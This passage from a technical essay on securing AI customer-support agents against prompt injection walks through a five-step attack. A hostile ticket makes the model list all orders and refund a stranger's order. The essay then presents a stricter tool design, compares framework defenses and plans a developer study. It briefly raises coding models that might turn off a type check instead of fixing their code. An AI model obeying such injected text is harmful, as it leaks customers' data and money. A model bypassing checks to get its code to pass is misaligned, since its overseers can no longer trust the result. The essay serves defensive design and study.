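A sensible developer could write this, because the free-text condition lets the agent find "the blue coat I bought in spring" and the program works well on tickets without malicious text. Official examples contain similar code. In LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a tool called `execute_sql` takes a whole query from the model. LangChain's *Runtime* uses an f-string to put the user's name in the system prompt, which is unsafe if users choose their own names. The support agent in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* cancels whichever order number the model supplies, and the example doesn't check whose order it is. Developers copy short examples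 like these, even though they were written to illustrate other features.

Now a hostile customer submits a ticket that begins with a complaint about a late parcel and continues with what claims to be the shop's new refund procedure. If the model follows it, the attack could go like this:

1. The f-string puts the ticket in the system message, so the false procedure has the same role as the developer's directions.
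2. The model calls `find_orders` with a condition that is true for every order. The attacker doesn't have to break out of any quotation marks, because the developer left part of the query for the model to write.
3. The database returns other customers' orders, and the framework adds them to the conversation.
4. The model calls `issue_refund` with a stranger's order number, the attacker's account and an amount from the ticket. The function doesn't check whether these belong together.
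5. The reply goes to the attacker and may include other customers' names and addresses.

A good current model might well ignore the false procedure. But Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises developers to assume that an attacker can make an agent do anything it could do for a user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar danger in a furniture shop's chatbot, where a customer could try to return someone else's order. They suggest asking for the customer's credentials before such an action, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session.

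### The stricter version

```python
@tool(model_sets=["order_id"])
def find_order(session, order_id: int):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT item, price, status FROM orders "
        "WHERE id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
        (order_id, session.customer_id))

def over_50_pounds(session, order_id, pence):
    return session.refunded_today + pence > 5_000

@tool(model_sets=["order_id", "pence"], approval=over_50_pounds)
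def issue_refund(session, order_id: int, pence: int):
    return payments.refund(order_id, pence,
                           customer=session.customer_id,
                           limit=session.refund_limit)

def handle(ticket, session):
    return run_agent(
        instructions="You work for a shop's support desk. "
                     "Help the customer with the ticket.",
        data=[Untrusted(ticket)],
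        tools=[find_order, issue_refund],
        session=session)
```

The `instructions` argument has the type `LiteralString`, so a type checker rejects an f-string that contains the ticket. The `data` argument accepts only `Untrusted` objects, which the framework puts in a user message. The web server creates `session` when the customer logs in, and the framework passes it to the tools without describing it to the model.

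The function `payments.refund` is ordinary code that checks that the order belongs to the customer, that the amount is positive and no more than the unrefunded part of the customer's payment, and that the day's refunds stay within the limit. It sends the money to the card used to pay for the order.

Suppose the same ticket completely misleads the model again. The model can't write SQL conditions, and looking up a stranger's order number returns nothing. The ownership check blocks a refund on that order. The model can't change an address either, because the developer left that function out.

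| Choice | What it prevents | What it costs | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from source code, tickets as `Untrusted` | customers' text in the system message | a new release of the program for each change to the instructions | a ticket that misleads the model from a user message |
| Fixed query with the session's customer | access to other customers' orders, changes to the query | a new tool for each kind of search | hostile text in the customer's own order records |
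| Customer and limit from the session | refunds on strangers' orders, unlimited sums | separate tools for gifts and for staff who act for a customer | false claims within the limit |
| Approval above £50 | large refunds that nobody has checked | delay, staff time, and code to pause and resume the agent | requests that mislead the reviewer |
| Two tools instead of three | address changes | another way for customers to change an address | misuse of the remaining tools |

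The program is only a few lines longer, but the agent is less flexible. A customer who has forgotten an order number gets no help until the developer adds a tool that lists recent orders. Someone would have to write filters for dates and product types before the agent could search for the blue coat. A support manager who used to edit the agent's instructions on a web page now has to ask a developer. The shop could allow such edits through a conversion function that a reviewer approves, as Google does with its safe types.

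Unlike a `SafeSQL` wrapper, `Untrusted` is safe to misuse, because wrapping the wrong text in it only gives that text less authority. The agent may then work badly, which the developer is likely to notice.

### Attacks that remain

The customer can still lie. If a ticket claims that a parcel never arrived, the agent may refund the order, and no interface can establish whether the claim is true. The loss is limited, though, because the attacker must first buy something and can't get back more than they paid.

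The protection also depends on the login. If the shop accepted tickets by email and identified customers by the sender's address, an attacker could forge the address and receive details of someone else's orders. The refund would still go to the real customer's card.

Attackers might also split a large refund into small ones, so `over_50_pounds` adds up the day's refunds instead of looking at one amount. But if the model requests two £30 refunds at the same moment, a framework that checks both before running either will find each of them below £50. The payment code therefore has to check the total again when it records each refund.

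The agent's reply can also leak data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe customers who unknowingly paste a malicious prompt into a chatbot, which then puts their private data into a web address. If the reply includes an image with that address, the customer's browser may send the data to the attacker when it loads the image. The stricter version limits this leak to the customer's own data, and the shop can prevent it by showing replies as plain text without images or links. The agent could also write something embarrassing that a customer might screenshot and publish.

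Finally, the person who approves large refunds can make mistakes, or can approve requests without checking them, leaving only what the Frontier Model Forum calls the "illusion of oversight". Reviewers are more likely to catch a bad refund if the screen shows the order's price and delivery status from the database instead of the model's explanation of why the customer deserves the money.

### What current frameworks offer

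LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Microsoft Agent Framework provide many of the parts for the stricter version, but developers have to put them together. The table is based on current LangChain and OpenAI documentation and on Microsoft documentation as of June 2026.

| Feature | LangChain | OpenAI Agents SDK | Microsoft Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only from source code | no, accepts ordinary strings | no, accepts ordinary strings | no, accepts ordinary strings |
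| Customer's identity from the session | available, opt-in | available, opt-in | possible with extra code |
| Approval before a tool runs | available, opt-in for each tool | available, opt-in for each tool | available, opt-in for each tool |

Microsoft's framework does have one relevant safe default, treating text without a stated role as a user message. Its documentation also tells developers never to put untrusted input in a system message, but the framework doesn't enforce this.

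**Session values.** In LangChain, a tool can declare a parameter called `runtime`, which the framework fills in automatically, according to LangChain's *ToolRuntime*. The order lookup would begin like this:

```python
@tool
def find_order(order_id: int, runtime: ToolRuntime[Session]) -> str:
    """Look up one of the customer's orders."""
    customer = runtime.context.customer_id
```

OpenAI's tools receive a similar object. OpenAI's *Context Management* explains that the model sees only the conversation history, so the object stays in the application. In Microsoft's framework, a developer can write a function that runs before each tool call and replaces an argument with a value from the session. The function should stop with an error if the session has no customer ID. Otherwise, the tool would use the ID the model supplied.

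These features work well, but developers can easily overlook them. Someone who makes `customer_id` an ordinary parameter gets a working agent and no warning.

**Approval.** Microsoft's documentation states that all tools run without user approval by default. The complete example in Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* turns approval off for a weather tool, with a comment that this is for brevity and that developers should require approval in production. Developers who copy the code will see the comment, but following it literally would mean asking people to approve weather reports, which is likely to teach them to click without reading.

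LangChain's approval feature applies only to the tools a developer lists. If the shop later adds a tool and nobody updates the list, the new tool runs without approval. LangChain can also make approval depend on the arguments, as the £50 rule requires, but its two examples are weak. One lets any query that starts with `SELECT` run unreviewed, although such a query could read every customer's record. The other allows any file path that starts with `/workspace/`, without resolving any `..` in it.

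In LangChain, the £50 rule could let through a refund that a supervisor rejected. LangChain runs the condition again when the agent resumes, and if the result has changed to "no approval needed", the tool runs despite the rejection. Suppose a customer has already received £30 that day and asks for another £30 just before midnight. The total would be £60, so the agent pauses. A supervisor rejects the refund the next morning, but `refunded_today` has reset to zero, so LangChain issues it anyway. LangChain's documentation warns that the condition must give the same answer both times. A developer could comply by saving the day's total when the agent pauses.

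All three frameworks describe approval mainly as coming from the application's user. In the shop, that user is the customer, who would approve the refund. The developer has to send the request to a member of staff instead, and save the paused agent until someone answers.

A safe default for approval is hard to introduce later. In *Python*, a June 2026 code change for Microsoft's framework, westey-m (2026) proposed requiring approval for all six built-in file tools, most of which ran without it. Developers could then approve reading automatically and still review writing and deleting. But the new default would have stopped one of Microsoft's own sample programs from using its file tools, so westey-m added a rule to the sample that approves every file operation automatically.

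Microsoft Agent Framework also includes a version of FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues designed for labelling untrusted text. In June it was opt-in, experimental and available only in Python. A developer adds a `SecureAgentConfig` object to the agent, and can then specify that a tool becomes unavailable once the agent has read untrusted text.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the feature in May. It said that results from a tool without a label counted as trusted, and asked whether a stricter default would be better. By June, the documentation listed such results as untrusted by default, so forgetting a label now leads to too much caution instead of too little.

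FIDES still fits the shop's agent poorly. It treats a ticket fetched by a tool as untrusted, but according to Microsoft, other content without a label counts as trusted. That appears to include a ticket that the developer passes in as an ordinary message and forgets to label. That default makes sense for an assistant that should protect its user, but not for a shop whose user may be the attacker.

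Even if tickets are correctly labeled as untrusted, a rule that blocks refunds after the agent reads untrusted text would block every refund, or send every one to a person, because every refund follows a ticket. The shop would do better to allow refunds after the agent reads a ticket and rely on the ownership check and the limits. It could keep the strict rule for tools that no ticket should trigger, such as one that edits the refund policy.

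### Testing the interfaces on developers

The stricter version looks safer in theory, but so did the Rust library whose users never finished. Researchers could test whether the stricter version helps by randomly assigning developers to one of the two interfaces and having them build the shop's agent.

Both interfaces should be thin layers over the same library, with documentation of the same length and the same examples wherever possible. Otherwise, better examples for one interface could explain the result, as they may have in the encryption studies. A computer should assign participants to the two groups, balancing them for professional experience.

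The researchers would give participants a small shop database, a fake payment service and 20 tickets from honest customers. The instructions would not mention security or attacks. They would state the shop's business rules, such as that customers may see and get refunds for their own orders, and that a supervisor approves refunds above £50, because developers could hardly be blamed for breaking rules they had not been given. Afterwards, the researchers would explain the real purpose and let participants withdraw their data.

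**Scoring.** Reviewers who read the code would immediately know which interface it used. The researchers could instead score what each program does. They would replace the language model with a script that makes the most harmful tool calls the program allows, and check four things:

- whether a marker word in the ticket appears in the system message
- whether a lookup returns another customer's order
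- whether a refund succeeds on another customer's order or beyond the limit
- whether refunds totalling more than £50 succeed without approval

Because of the script, the results don't depend on how well any particular model resists prompt injection. Participants will name and design their tools differently, so someone has to adapt the harmful calls to each program. That person should see only the list of tools sent to the model. The list may still reveal the interface, so the researchers should ask the scorers to guess each program's group and report how often the guesses were right.

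A program would count as insecure if it handles the honest tickets but fails any of the four checks. Keyczar's results show why the researchers also need to report how many programs don't work at all.

The stricter interface makes some of these flaws hard to write by accident, so a good result on the basic task would not be very surprising. A follow-up task should therefore require something the interface doesn't directly support, such as letting a support manager edit the agent's instructions. Developers might then work around the `LiteralString` check, much as PyNaCl's users improvised their key storage.

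**Sample size.** Suppose the researchers expect 60% of solutions to be insecure with the conventional interface and want to detect a fall to 35%. These are planning figures, which a small pilot study could improve. They want an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none. The standard formula for the number in each group is:

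*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.475 × 0.525) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.65)]² ÷ (0.60 − 0.35)²

The value 0.475 is the average of 60% and 35%, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The two terms in the square brackets are 1.384 and 0.574. The square of their sum is about 3.84, and dividing that by 0.0625 gives 61.4, so each group needs 62 people with usable results. A more cautious test designed for small samples would need about 70.

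With only 20 people in each group, as in the larger student password study, the researchers would have about a 35% chance of detecting this fall. Smaller effects need many more people:

| Insecure solutions, conventional | Insecure solutions, stricter | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 62 |
| 60% | 45% | 173 |
| 60% | 50% | 388 |

A study would also need many participants to show that the stricter interface doesn't stop people from finishing. If 80% finish with either interface, ruling out a drop of ten percentage points would take about 200 people in each group (with 80% power and a one-sided 5% significance level). A study with 62 people could detect a large gain in security and still miss a moderate loss in usability.

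The study would be affordable. Paying 124 participants €200 each, the higher fee in the freelancer experiment, would cost about €25,000, plus extra for those who drop out. Unpaid volunteers would be cheaper but much less reliable. Only about one in six of those who agreed to take part in the Python encryption study finished with usable results, so getting 124 results at that rate would require about 760 volunteers.

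A parallel experiment would give several coding models the same task and documentation, have each write the agent a few hundred times for each interface, and score the results in the same way. The researchers should let the models run their code and fix errors, as they would in ordinary use, and record whether a model responds to a type error by moving the ticket or by turning off the check.

Hundreds of runs from one model give a precise result only for that model and that wording of the task, and they are not equivalent to hundreds of developers. The researchers should therefore vary the wording and report each model separately. Familiarity could also bias the comparison, because models have been trained on much code in the conventional style and none written for a new interface. Giving both interfaces unfamiliar names would reduce this bias but not remove it.

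Human participants will probably want to use coding assistants too. Banning the assistants would make the task unlike ordinary work, so the researchers should allow them and record which ones people use. They could then see how often developers noticed and corrected flaws that an assistant had written.
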